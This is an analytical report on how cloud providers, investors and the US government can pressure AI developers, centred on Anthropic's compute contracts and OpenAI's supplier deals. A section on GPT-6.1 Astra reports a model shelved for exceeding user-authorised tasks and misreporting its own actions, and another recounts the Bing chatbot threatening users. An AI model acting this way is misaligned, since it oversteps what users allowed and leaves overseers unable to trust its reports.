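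The other way is to estimate electrical power, the industry's usual measure of data centres. In June, $1.25 billion a month paid for about 325,000 Nvidia chips. At the same price per chip, $3.1 billion a month would pay for about 800,000. SpaceX's first data centre, Colossus 1, had a little over 300 megawatts for 220,000 chips, or about 1.4 kilowatts each. At that rate, 800,000 chips would need 1.1 gigawatts. Newer chips need more power, and at 2 kilowatts each the total would be 1.6 gigawatts. Either total is possible for SpaceX. It had about 1.7 gigawatts running at the end of September, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026), a Chinese news report, and expected to have 2.5 to 3 by the end of the year.

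According to figures in another post by Parekh, Anthropic's total capacity was heading for about 5 gigawatts in 2026, which would put SpaceX's share between 22 and 32 per cent. Both methods involve guesswork, but they give fairly similar results. Without SpaceX, Anthropic would probably lose between a fifth and a third of its compute.

Ninety days' notice is too short to build a replacement. The fastest well-known example is Colossus itself, where xAI said it got the first 100,000 chips running in 122 days in 2024 by using an empty factory and bringing in its own generators. That was a month longer than the notice period, for about an eighth of the chips. A large data centre more often takes a couple of years, and connecting it to the electricity grid can take longer.

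Other suppliers are already building capacity for Anthropic, however, so it would not have to start from nothing. By Parekh's figures, its capacity grows from 5 gigawatts in 2026 to 9.5 in 2027, or nearly 0.4 gigawatts a month. If those are year-end figures and the growth is steady, Anthropic would have about 6.9 gigawatts at the end of May 2027. Without SpaceX it would have between 5.3 and 5.8, still more than at the end of 2026. New construction would make up the loss in three or four months.

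That schedule may be too optimistic. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) found that Anthropic had contracted for 15 gigawatts by October. It matched only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts of that to particular sites, and forecast that this capacity would be running in 2028. If Anthropic's capacity grew half as fast as Parekh's figures imply, the company would have less compute in May 2027 than in December 2026, and would need six to nine months to recover.

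Anthropic planned to use the new capacity for growth, even on the faster schedule. If SpaceX suddenly withdrew, Anthropic would keep running but lose several months' progress while its competitors kept adding chips. Customers might not notice at first, because Anthropic could protect its existing products by slowing work on future ones. By Kahn's account, it spent $9.7 billion on compute for research and development in the first half of 2026 and $2.4 billion on serving customers.

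There is some evidence that Anthropic would struggle to rent the missing chips from someone else. In June, SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, that Anthropic's capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because of the shortage of compute. If there were plenty of customers for 800,000 chips, there would be few idle chips for Anthropic to rent. But SpaceX had a reason to overstate the demand, because it was arguing that it did not depend on Anthropic and so did not have to publish the contracts.

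According to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), another Chinese report, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya suggested in November that SpaceX could use the notice clause to cancel the agreement and offer it again at two or three times the price. He thought Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. He also thought newly elected Democratic governors might slow the building of data centres. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had campaigned for a pause in approving new ones.

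His argument about the shortage is sound, but the price is probably too high. Anthropic earned a little over two dollars for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter. If the rent doubled, Anthropic would lose most of what it makes on SpaceX's chips. If it tripled, the chips would cost Anthropic more than they bring in, unless it raised its prices. Musk replied that the clause could also hurt SpaceX, which would lose revenue if compute became cheap and plentiful.

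Musk has also said he won't use it to hurt Anthropic. In July he promised never to cut off the company's access, according to iMasters' *Elon Musk aluga servidores para a rival Anthropic* (2026). In November, after reports that Anthropic might stop renting in the middle of 2027, he said SpaceX would gladly take the compute back but that he expected the opposite. He suggested Anthropic could ask for another 10 gigawatts, twice its total capacity in 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). A promise on social media does not change the contract, and the same 90 days would be more dangerous if Anthropic rented much more from SpaceX.

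The first condition for leverage holds only partly for Anthropic's cloud providers, because Anthropic has several large ones and none supplies most of its compute. The second condition holds for at least a few months. It would hold for longer if two large providers withdrew together, because the new capacity could not replace both.

### OpenAI's wider circle of suppliers

OpenAI once relied on Microsoft alone for cloud computing. In October 2025 it agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services, but Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new compute contracts. A few days later OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion agreement with Amazon, which the two companies expanded by $100 billion in February 2026. OpenAI also had a contract with Oracle, a business software company that has become a large cloud provider, reported at about $300 billion over roughly five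 years. Its contracts with CoreWeave were worth up to $22.4 billion.

Together these contracts came to about $710 billion. The sum is not directly comparable with Anthropic's $895.4 billion, because the contracts run for different periods and Anthropic's total includes leased chips. But OpenAI's arrangement is similar. Its largest cloud contract accounted for about 42 per cent of the $710 billion, and Microsoft's for about 35 per cent. If OpenAI lost either, its other suppliers could not quickly fill the gap, especially since Oracle had yet to build much of what it had promised.

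In September and October 2025, OpenAI also announced agreements with chip designers, under which it planned to use 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and 10 gigawatts of chips that it would design with Broadcom. AMD offered OpenAI the right to buy up to about a tenth of AMD's shares for almost nothing if certain targets were met. A customer can therefore become a part-owner of its supplier, as well as the reverse. Designing its own chip may eventually make OpenAI less dependent on Nvidia, but OpenAI still needs another company to manufacture the chip.

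A developer can also secure compute by limiting what its suppliers sell to competitors. One of OpenAI's suppliers disclosed in the risk factors section of a share filing that its agreement with OpenAI stops it from selling certain products and services to named competitors. Deals of this kind leave those competitors with fewer possible suppliers, so a developer may have only a few to choose from even in a market with a dozen.

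### Developers that own their compute

Google depends much less on outside cloud providers. It designs its own chips, runs its own data centres and trains its Gemini models in them, so no cloud provider could stop it from training or releasing a model by closing its account. Alphabet, its parent company, forecast in February 2026 that it would spend $175 billion to $185 billion on capital investments that year, much of it on servers and data centres. Anthropic's $482 million in six months is tiny by comparison.

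Yet Google rents compute too. It agreed to pay SpaceX about $920 million a month until June 2029, according to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026). That is about $11 billion a year, or 6 per cent of the investment Alphabet was forecasting. Google's contract has an exit clause similar to Anthropic's, but Google could lose SpaceX's chips without losing a large part of its capacity. The deal is better evidence that compute is scarce than that Google depends on SpaceX, since even one of the world's largest owners of compute could not build fast enough to meet its own demand.

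SpaceX also owns large data centres and develops Grok. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that it rents out so much of its compute that those two customers now provide more than half of its revenue. If they left, SpaceX could use some of that compute for its own models. Unlike Google, SpaceX mostly uses Nvidia's chips, so it depends on a chip designer as well as a manufacturer.

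Google and SpaceX both need TSMC. Samsung and Intel can also make advanced chips, but engineers have to adapt a design meant for TSMC to a different manufacturing process and test it again, which can take a year or more. The new factory also needs enough spare capacity for the order.

Huawei, the Chinese technology company, took about three years to replace TSMC as the maker of its advanced chips. Like Google, it designed the chips and had TSMC make them. In May 2020 the US government barred manufacturers that used American technology from making Huawei's designs without a licence. TSMC could finish orders already in production, and Huawei stockpiled chips before shipments stopped in September. Huawei kept putting those chips in new phones, but it had no newly made advanced chip of its own to sell until August 2023. SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, made that chip using a process several years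 behind TSMC's.

Huawei had a large stock, a great deal of money and the support of its government, and it still needed three years to find an inferior replacement. Google would have one advantage in that position, because its existing data centres would keep working while it looked for a replacement. Chips last for several years, so it could keep running its current models and train new ones on the chips it had. It would fall behind its competitors only as they installed newer chips, which they couldn't do if TSMC had stopped supplying everyone.

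## Have cloud providers and investors changed decisions to release a model?

No cloud provider or investor is publicly known to have stopped an AI developer from releasing a model because it thought the model too dangerous. Backers have affected where developers sell their models and how soon customers get them. But in the best-documented disputes, the backer wanted to release models sooner than some people at the developer did.

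### How Microsoft's hold on OpenAI loosened

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. By September 2024 it had promised a total of $13 billion. For more than five years OpenAI had no other company hosting its models, so in practice Microsoft could have stopped a release by refusing to run the model.

The contract protected OpenAI in one respect, because Microsoft's licence covered only technology that fell short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence across a wide range of tasks. Reports disagree about who would have decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* reports that Microsoft would have decided, while Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, reports that the two companies would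 have decided together. OpenAI's own description of its structure, which is better evidence for the early years, gave the decision to its board. From October 2025, an independent panel had to confirm any declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI.

On paper, the clause therefore let OpenAI withhold its most powerful systems from Microsoft, but it was poorly suited to stopping an ordinary risky release. To withhold one worrying model, the board would have had to announce that OpenAI had built AGI. It never made that announcement, which would have disrupted the whole commercial relationship and probably led to a lawsuit.

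Microsoft gave up its exclusive hosting rights in 2025, but its cloud, Azure, was still the only public cloud where customers could get OpenAI's most capable models directly. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI and became the only outside cloud provider to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. Microsoft worried that this would break its contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Foley writes that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the deal but took no legal action.

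The two companies renegotiated instead, and announced new terms on 27 April 2026. OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue from them. The companies also removed the AGI clause. OpenAI's products still launch first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support them or chooses not to.

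That exception weakens any veto Microsoft might have had. If Microsoft declines to offer a model because it thinks the model is too dangerous, OpenAI can now launch it on another cloud, which it could not have done in 2022. Microsoft would then lose the sales without preventing the release.

Without the AGI clause, OpenAI also can no longer keep a model from Microsoft by declaring it too advanced. It is unclear from the public summaries of the agreement whether Microsoft's licence covers a model that OpenAI has trained but decided not to release. If it does, OpenAI's caution might not keep such a model off the market.

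Microsoft's contract with OpenAI affected OpenAI's deployment plans in 2026. But the dispute was about which company would sell OpenAI's products, and nobody reported that Microsoft objected to Frontier on safety grounds.

### What federal investigators found

In January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer protection law, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), covers documents up to September 2024 and mostly leaves out which company did what.

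In at least one partnership, the developer effectively could not release a new model on its own before launching it on its partner's cloud. The purpose was to stop developers from winning customers away from the cloud by giving their own service better models. One provider said its "core ask" was to get new models and updates at the same time as the developer's own customers. This right resembles a veto because a provider could hold up a release by being slow to launch the model, but doing so would also delay the provider's own sales.

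At least one partnership gave the provider advance notice of important decisions, and at least one let the provider's executives consult with or advise the developer. Microsoft also had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person, Reid Hoffman, sat on the boards of both companies for more than three years. The staff found that companies varied in how much they used such rights. One provider received its partner's weekly revenue figures, and at least one partnership allowed the companies to place engineers in each other's teams. A provider with that much access would probably know about a big release well before the public did.

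The documents also give some evidence of how much a provider would lose by cutting off a developer. One provider noted that if its partner ran out of money, it could rent the data centres to others or use them itself. The same reasoning would apply if the provider chose to withdraw. Another described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models became competitive. Once it no longer needed its partner's models, it could more credibly threaten to withdraw.

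Investment gives a provider a reason to want influence over a developer, but it also makes the provider's most drastic threat, shutting off the developer's compute, expensive to carry out. Amazon's $238.7 billion holding in Anthropic would lose much of its value if Amazon shut off Anthropic's compute.

### Who can vote at Anthropic

Owning a large part of Anthropic gives its business partners almost no formal power over it. Their Class N shares carry no votes except where the law requires it. If a partner sells these shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally become Class A shares with one vote each, according to Anthropic. Even Class A votes give shareholders little power over the company.

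The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can generally elect and remove a majority of the company's directors through a special class of shares. The seven co-founders jointly control another special share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors. Even if all the other shareholders voted together, they could not elect any of those directors against the founders' wishes.

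Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The company's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This legal status would help its directors defend a decision to hold back a profitable model.

These arrangements protect Anthropic's leaders from investors, whether the investors want more caution or less, but they do not ensure that the leaders will be cautious. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than a safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

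### The safety board that releases skipped

Microsoft had a formal role in OpenAI's release decisions. The two companies set up a Deployment Safety Board, with members from both, to review powerful models before public release.

The known disputes are about models that went ahead without the joint board's approval. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its search engine, Bing, on some users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that the test had used an unreleased version of GPT-4 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed that the test had included an early version of the model before the board reviewed it.

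Executives at OpenAI also seem to have been lax about the reviews. *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes a meeting at which Altman told his directors that the joint board had approved three new features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and learned that the joint board had approved only one. Altman later said that OpenAI's lawyers thought GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version, did not need the joint board's review. When a colleague checked, the company's top lawyer did not know where Altman had got that idea.

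The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to take more time before releasing its Bing chatbot, because the model might give inaccurate or bizarre answers. Microsoft released it anyway in February 2023. Within days the chatbot had threatened some users and told a reporter to leave his wife, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

Microsoft had reason to hurry because it hoped to take customers from Google, whose search business was much larger. OpenAI also wanted the partnership to succeed, but its reputation would suffer if people blamed its model for the chatbot's behaviour. A backer can therefore gain more than the developer from an early release while bearing less of the damage to the developer's reputation. Nobody has reported that Microsoft's members of the joint board ever blocked a model.

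### What Microsoft contributed to Altman's return

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal power to do this. Microsoft had no seat on the board, so it could not vote to reverse the decision, and it learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

Over the weekend, investors and employees pressed the board to bring Altman back. Late on Sunday the board instead appointed Emmett Shear as temporary chief executive. A few hours later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them and saying Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone.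 By Tuesday night the board had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left.

Employees who quit a company such as OpenAI usually need to find investors, compute and a new model before they can continue their work. Microsoft could provide all three. It had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, and Nadella boasted that week, in a remark that the FTC quotes, "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". Microsoft's offer made it much harder for the board to refuse, because the board could have ended up in charge of a company with almost no employees while the same people built the same models at Microsoft.

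But the board would have been in trouble even without Microsoft's offer. Employees had begun to rally behind Altman before Nadella announced it. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal in doubt. The directors barely explained their reasons. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had voted to dismiss Altman and then signed the letter demanding his return. The employees might have won Altman's return even if they had threatened to leave for a new company instead of Microsoft, though Microsoft's offer probably sped it up.

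This dispute was also not about whether to release a model, and Shear said that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. It still matters for release decisions because a backer without a vote helped undo a decision by the people legally in charge. A board that wanted to stop a profitable release would have to consider whether its employees might leave and whether a backer with enough compute might hire them.

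### When cloud providers cut off other customers

Cloud providers have shut out customers whose behaviour they objected to. Amazon hosted Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend its account the next night because Parler could not keep threats of violence off its site. Apple and Google had removed Parler's app from their stores or were about to.

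Parler was offline for about five weeks, until it found a smaller hosting company. It sued Amazon, but a federal judge refused to order Amazon to take it back. So a cloud provider can cut off a customer within two days, and the customer may have to find another host before a court helps.

Microsoft acted more slowly against Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. In August 2025 The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that the unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Azure. Microsoft investigated and announced on 25 September that it had cut off the unit's access to some cloud storage and AI services. According to The Guardian, the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the first report and planned to take it to Amazon.

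The Israeli case suggests two difficulties for a cloud provider that wants to stop a risky use of AI. First, Microsoft did not look at what the unit stored and learned about it from journalists. A provider would notice a public launch but might not notice a developer using a model internally or giving it privately to one customer. Second, the unit seems to have had another provider available. If a developer's other hosts are willing to run the model, one provider's refusal only delays it.

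These companies also lost very little by cutting off Parler or one military unit. Anthropic's contract with Amazon alone is worth at least $110 billion, and Amazon sells Anthropic's models to its own customers. These cases show that cloud providers can in practice cut off a customer, but Amazon would have far more to lose by cutting off Anthropic.

### What Elon Musk said about taking back compute

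Musk is the only major supplier who has publicly tied a developer's compute to the behaviour of its AI. When SpaceX agreed to rent its first large data centre to Anthropic in May 2026, he wrote on X that SpaceX could take back the compute if Anthropic's AI acted in ways that "harm humanity". Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* that the companies' announcement did not include this condition and that it was unclear whether the contract did.

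Musk's posts are not a reliable guide to the contract. SpaceX's share filing did not mention the six-month lease he had described, according to The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*. The condition may not matter much once SpaceX can give 90 days' notice without having to show that Anthropic had harmed anybody. It can do so from January 2027 for part of the compute. A separate right to reclaim the compute would matter more if SpaceX could exercise it immediately.

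Musk's warning has a serious weakness as a way of preventing dangerous releases, because he did not explain what would count as harming humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, assumed that Musk would decide this himself, and called the arrangement a new form of supply chain risk for Anthropic. If Anthropic can't tell which release would break the condition, it might become more careful generally, but it might also just try to stay on good terms with Musk.

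Musk has a record of changing his mind. He called Anthropic "evil" three months before the deal, then spent time with its senior staff and said he was impressed. The investor Gene Munster told Roytburg that the deal had an 80 per cent chance of lasting two years, and that the remaining doubt was mostly about Musk. In July, Musk promised never to cut off Anthropic "in a way that hurt them badly", according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026), which could still allow a less harmful cutoff. There is no public sign that he has used the threat to influence a release.

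### Do the bills push towards release?

A developer that owes its suppliers a lot of money might feel it has to release a model it would otherwise hold back. Take-or-pay commitments seem to make this worse, because the developer can't save money by using less compute while it delays the release.

But Anthropic owes the money for its compute commitments whether or not it releases the model, so a delay affects its revenue and not its bills. In the meantime, it can use the compute to serve its existing models or do research, including research to fix whatever is wrong with the new one. The commitments push Anthropic towards release mainly by making it rely on rapid growth to pay its bills, and a delay could slow that growth.

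In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16,956 million and spent $9,863 million on compute and infrastructure, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That is 58 cents for every dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported a return to an operating loss. By Rijo's figures, the loss was $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Anthropic blamed this mainly on expensive short-term compute and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

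Suppose that Anthropic's revenue would normally keep growing by $5.4 billion a quarter, as it did in the third quarter. It would then earn about $121.8 billion over the next four quarters. Now suppose that it delays a major model by three months and saves nothing on compute. The cost depends on how much of the growth needed the new model, and on whether Anthropic can catch up afterwards:

| Effect of a three-month delay | Revenue lost over four quarters |
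|---|---|
| Half of one quarter's growth comes a quarter late, and Anthropic then catches up | $2.7 billion |
| All of one quarter's growth comes a quarter late, and Anthropic then catches up | $5.4 billion |
| Anthropic stays a full quarter's growth behind all year | $21.6 billion |
| It stays behind, and also loses customers worth a tenth of its third-quarter revenue | $28.4 billion |

Even the last case, which is harsh, would leave Anthropic with about $93.4 billion in revenue. It expects to pay $69.8 billion on its commitments in the year to September 2027. If its other costs, excluding the donation charges, stayed at their third-quarter level, they would add about $22.6 billion, and Anthropic would roughly break even.

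The estimate is crude because other costs will probably rise, and Anthropic may buy more short-term compute than it has committed to. Growth could also be much slower or faster than $5.4 billion a quarter. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that revenue over the four quarters would be $81.7 billion if growth slows sharply, and $193.6 billion if it continues at the third quarter's percentage rate. In the slower case, Anthropic's revenue would be about $10.7 billion less than the same costs even without a delay.

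Anthropic could afford that for some time. Mowshowitz estimated that it had $131 billion on hand in October, before its share offering and private sale raised another $117.6 billion. The total would cover the next year's commitments more than three times over, even if Anthropic earned nothing. In the earlier inequality, cash lets a developer avoid more of the loss, as larger reserves would have let Britain do.

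Anthropic's bills give it a reason to release models quickly, but it would not need to release a dangerous one to survive the next few months. A delay of a year or two would be harder to afford, because its customers can leave at short notice and its commitments keep growing. Its payments under one group of longer-term contracts rise from $29.2 billion in 2027 to $44.4 billion in 2028.

Competition may put more pressure on AI developers to move quickly than their bills do, and that pressure would remain even if they had no debts. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI can help build better AI. He also concluded that it would not slow down alone and would insist that the rest of the industry slow down too.

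Suppliers differ in how much they want a quick release. A company that only rents out data centres collects its take-or-pay fees even if a release is delayed, as long as the developer can pay. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic's models and own its shares, so a delay could cost them money directly. These three would therefore be more likely than a data centre company to press Anthropic to release a model early.

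### Why OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had bills of a similar size in September 2026, when it cancelled a major release, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model was to power ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the tasks users had authorised and whether it reported honestly on what it had done.

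OpenAI shelved Astra 6.1 even though its contracts with cloud providers came to about $710 billion, Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of the company, and Amazon had agreed to invest billions more. This is good evidence that large commitments do not force a developer to release every model it trains. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, described the decision as "seemingly unilateral" and credited OpenAI for it and for earlier pauses in developing other models over similar concerns. No report suggests that a backer demanded the cancellation or tried to prevent it.

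But the cancellation delayed OpenAI by only a matter of weeks. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before the news broke. OpenAI therefore had new products to sell while it worked on a replacement, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

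The model's faults would also have been bad for business, because companies would not want to give an AI agent access to their systems if it exceeded its instructions and then misreported what it had done. In this case, the cautious choice was roughly the profitable one too. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that could help someone build a biological weapon. Customers would have no commercial reason to avoid it, and a backer who sold it would have a strong reason to want it released.

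Jackson mainly objected to a private company deciding by itself whether to release a potentially dangerous product to the public. He wanted someone outside OpenAI to be responsible for that decision. OpenAI's cloud providers would be a strange choice, since they earn money when it releases models and have no public duty to protect anyone from those models.

### Pressure that would leave no record

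Backers may have influenced a release even though no case is public. A cloud provider could tell a developer that its new data centre would be late, give another customer priority during a shortage, ask for a higher price when a contract was renewed, or delay adding a model to the list it offers customers. Each of these has ordinary commercial explanations, so an outsider would have trouble telling it from a threat.

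The U.S. government's treatment of Britain's oil supply would look just as innocent without its internal papers. Historians only know that officials chose to "play hard-to-get" because someone at the meeting wrote it down and the State Department later published the record. Companies don't usually publish the minutes of their meetings, even decades later.

A developer can also decide not to release a model without being asked. If Anthropic's executives expected a release to anger Google, they might drop the idea without discussing it with Google. Journalists would then find no demand, refusal or threat to report.

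Still, an outright veto would be hard to keep secret, because hundreds of engineers might know that a model was finished and that a cloud provider had refused to run it. Disputes between Microsoft and OpenAI have often reached the press, including one about a small test in India. It seems likely that backers have rarely, if ever, refused outright to host a major model because of its dangers. Quieter influence could be common, but backers probably use it more often to speed up releases than to delay them, since they usually profit from releases.

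The FTC can find out more than journalists because it has the power to demand documents. It asked the five companies how their partnerships affected "decisions around new product releases". Its staff found that one partnership gave the cloud provider a say in certain matters, but the published report blacks out what they were.

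## What happened when the US government objected to a developer's decision?

In February 2026 the US government told Anthropic to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut it off from federal agencies and from every company that does business with the military. In 1956 the United States had punished Britain for invading Egypt, whereas it punished Anthropic for refusing a demand. Britain gave way within weeks, but Anthropic sued the government and kept its limits on military use.

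### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Pentagon users had more freedom than ordinary customers and could, for example, use Claude for offensive cyber operations. But the terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack a target by itself.

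In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its restrictions on autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, in which case a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans very well.

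Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the military. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would bar its products from defence systems and from contractors' work on them. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. These threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the second that it was essential.

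Amodei publicly refused on 26 February and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave those that relied on it up to six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

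The formal designation, dated 3 March, was much narrower than Hegseth's post. It barred Claude from military systems and defence contracts but left contractors free to deal with Anthropic on anything else. In his four-page memo justifying the designation, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had called Anthropic hostile. On 4 March he sent Amodei new contract language and told him, "I think we are very close here".

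### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had relied on two laws that have to be challenged in different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that it had acted without giving the company a fair chance to respond. She noted that nobody at the Pentagon had raised a supply chain risk until the press was covering the dispute.

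Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. But the government did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot see, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The Pentagon also tests each new model before using it.

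The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains that the law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that manipulation needs no bad motive and that training Claude to refuse some tasks, as Anthropic does, was enough. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that only its actions counted.

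The majority responded to the point about installed models by saying that the Pentagon will want newer versions of Claude, and Anthropic trains each one. The judges also pointed to occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests, and to a dispute over a military operation abroad. Press reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software company, about Claude's role in the January operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that he had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

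The majority rejected Anthropic's free speech claim, holding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. It also rejected the claim of unfair process. Anthropic had received the Pentagon's reasons on 19 March and replied, and Hegseth had turned down its appeal on 3 June, so the judges thought an earlier hearing would have made no difference.

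Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists manipulation alongside sabotage and "maliciously" adding unwanted functions, so she thought "manipulation" meant hidden, hostile acts, not a company openly enforcing its contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint on behalf of contractors generally in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

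The majority was right that a model trained to refuse some requests might refuse at a bad moment, but the Pentagon could use the same reasoning against any leading developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. In California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

Both rulings can stand because the laws define the risk differently, but they are harder to reconcile on the government's motive. Anthropic's refusal explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, which it was always free to do. It is a weaker explanation for why the government also tried to stop the Treasury from using Claude, or a contractor from using it for civilian work. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" in his announcement, which fits Lin's explanation better.

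On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three other major cases. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

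### What the designation did to Anthropic's business

Hegseth's post could have hurt Anthropic far more than losing the Pentagon as a customer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military. If Hegseth had enforced the post literally, all three would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and Anthropic could have lost most of its compute at once. This threat resembled the dollar shortage of 1956 more closely than anything else that has happened to an AI developer.

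But in early March all three cloud providers said they would keep offering Claude to customers for work unconnected with the Pentagon, and the formal designation did not require them to stop. Lin later ruled that Hegseth had no legal authority for the wider boycott.

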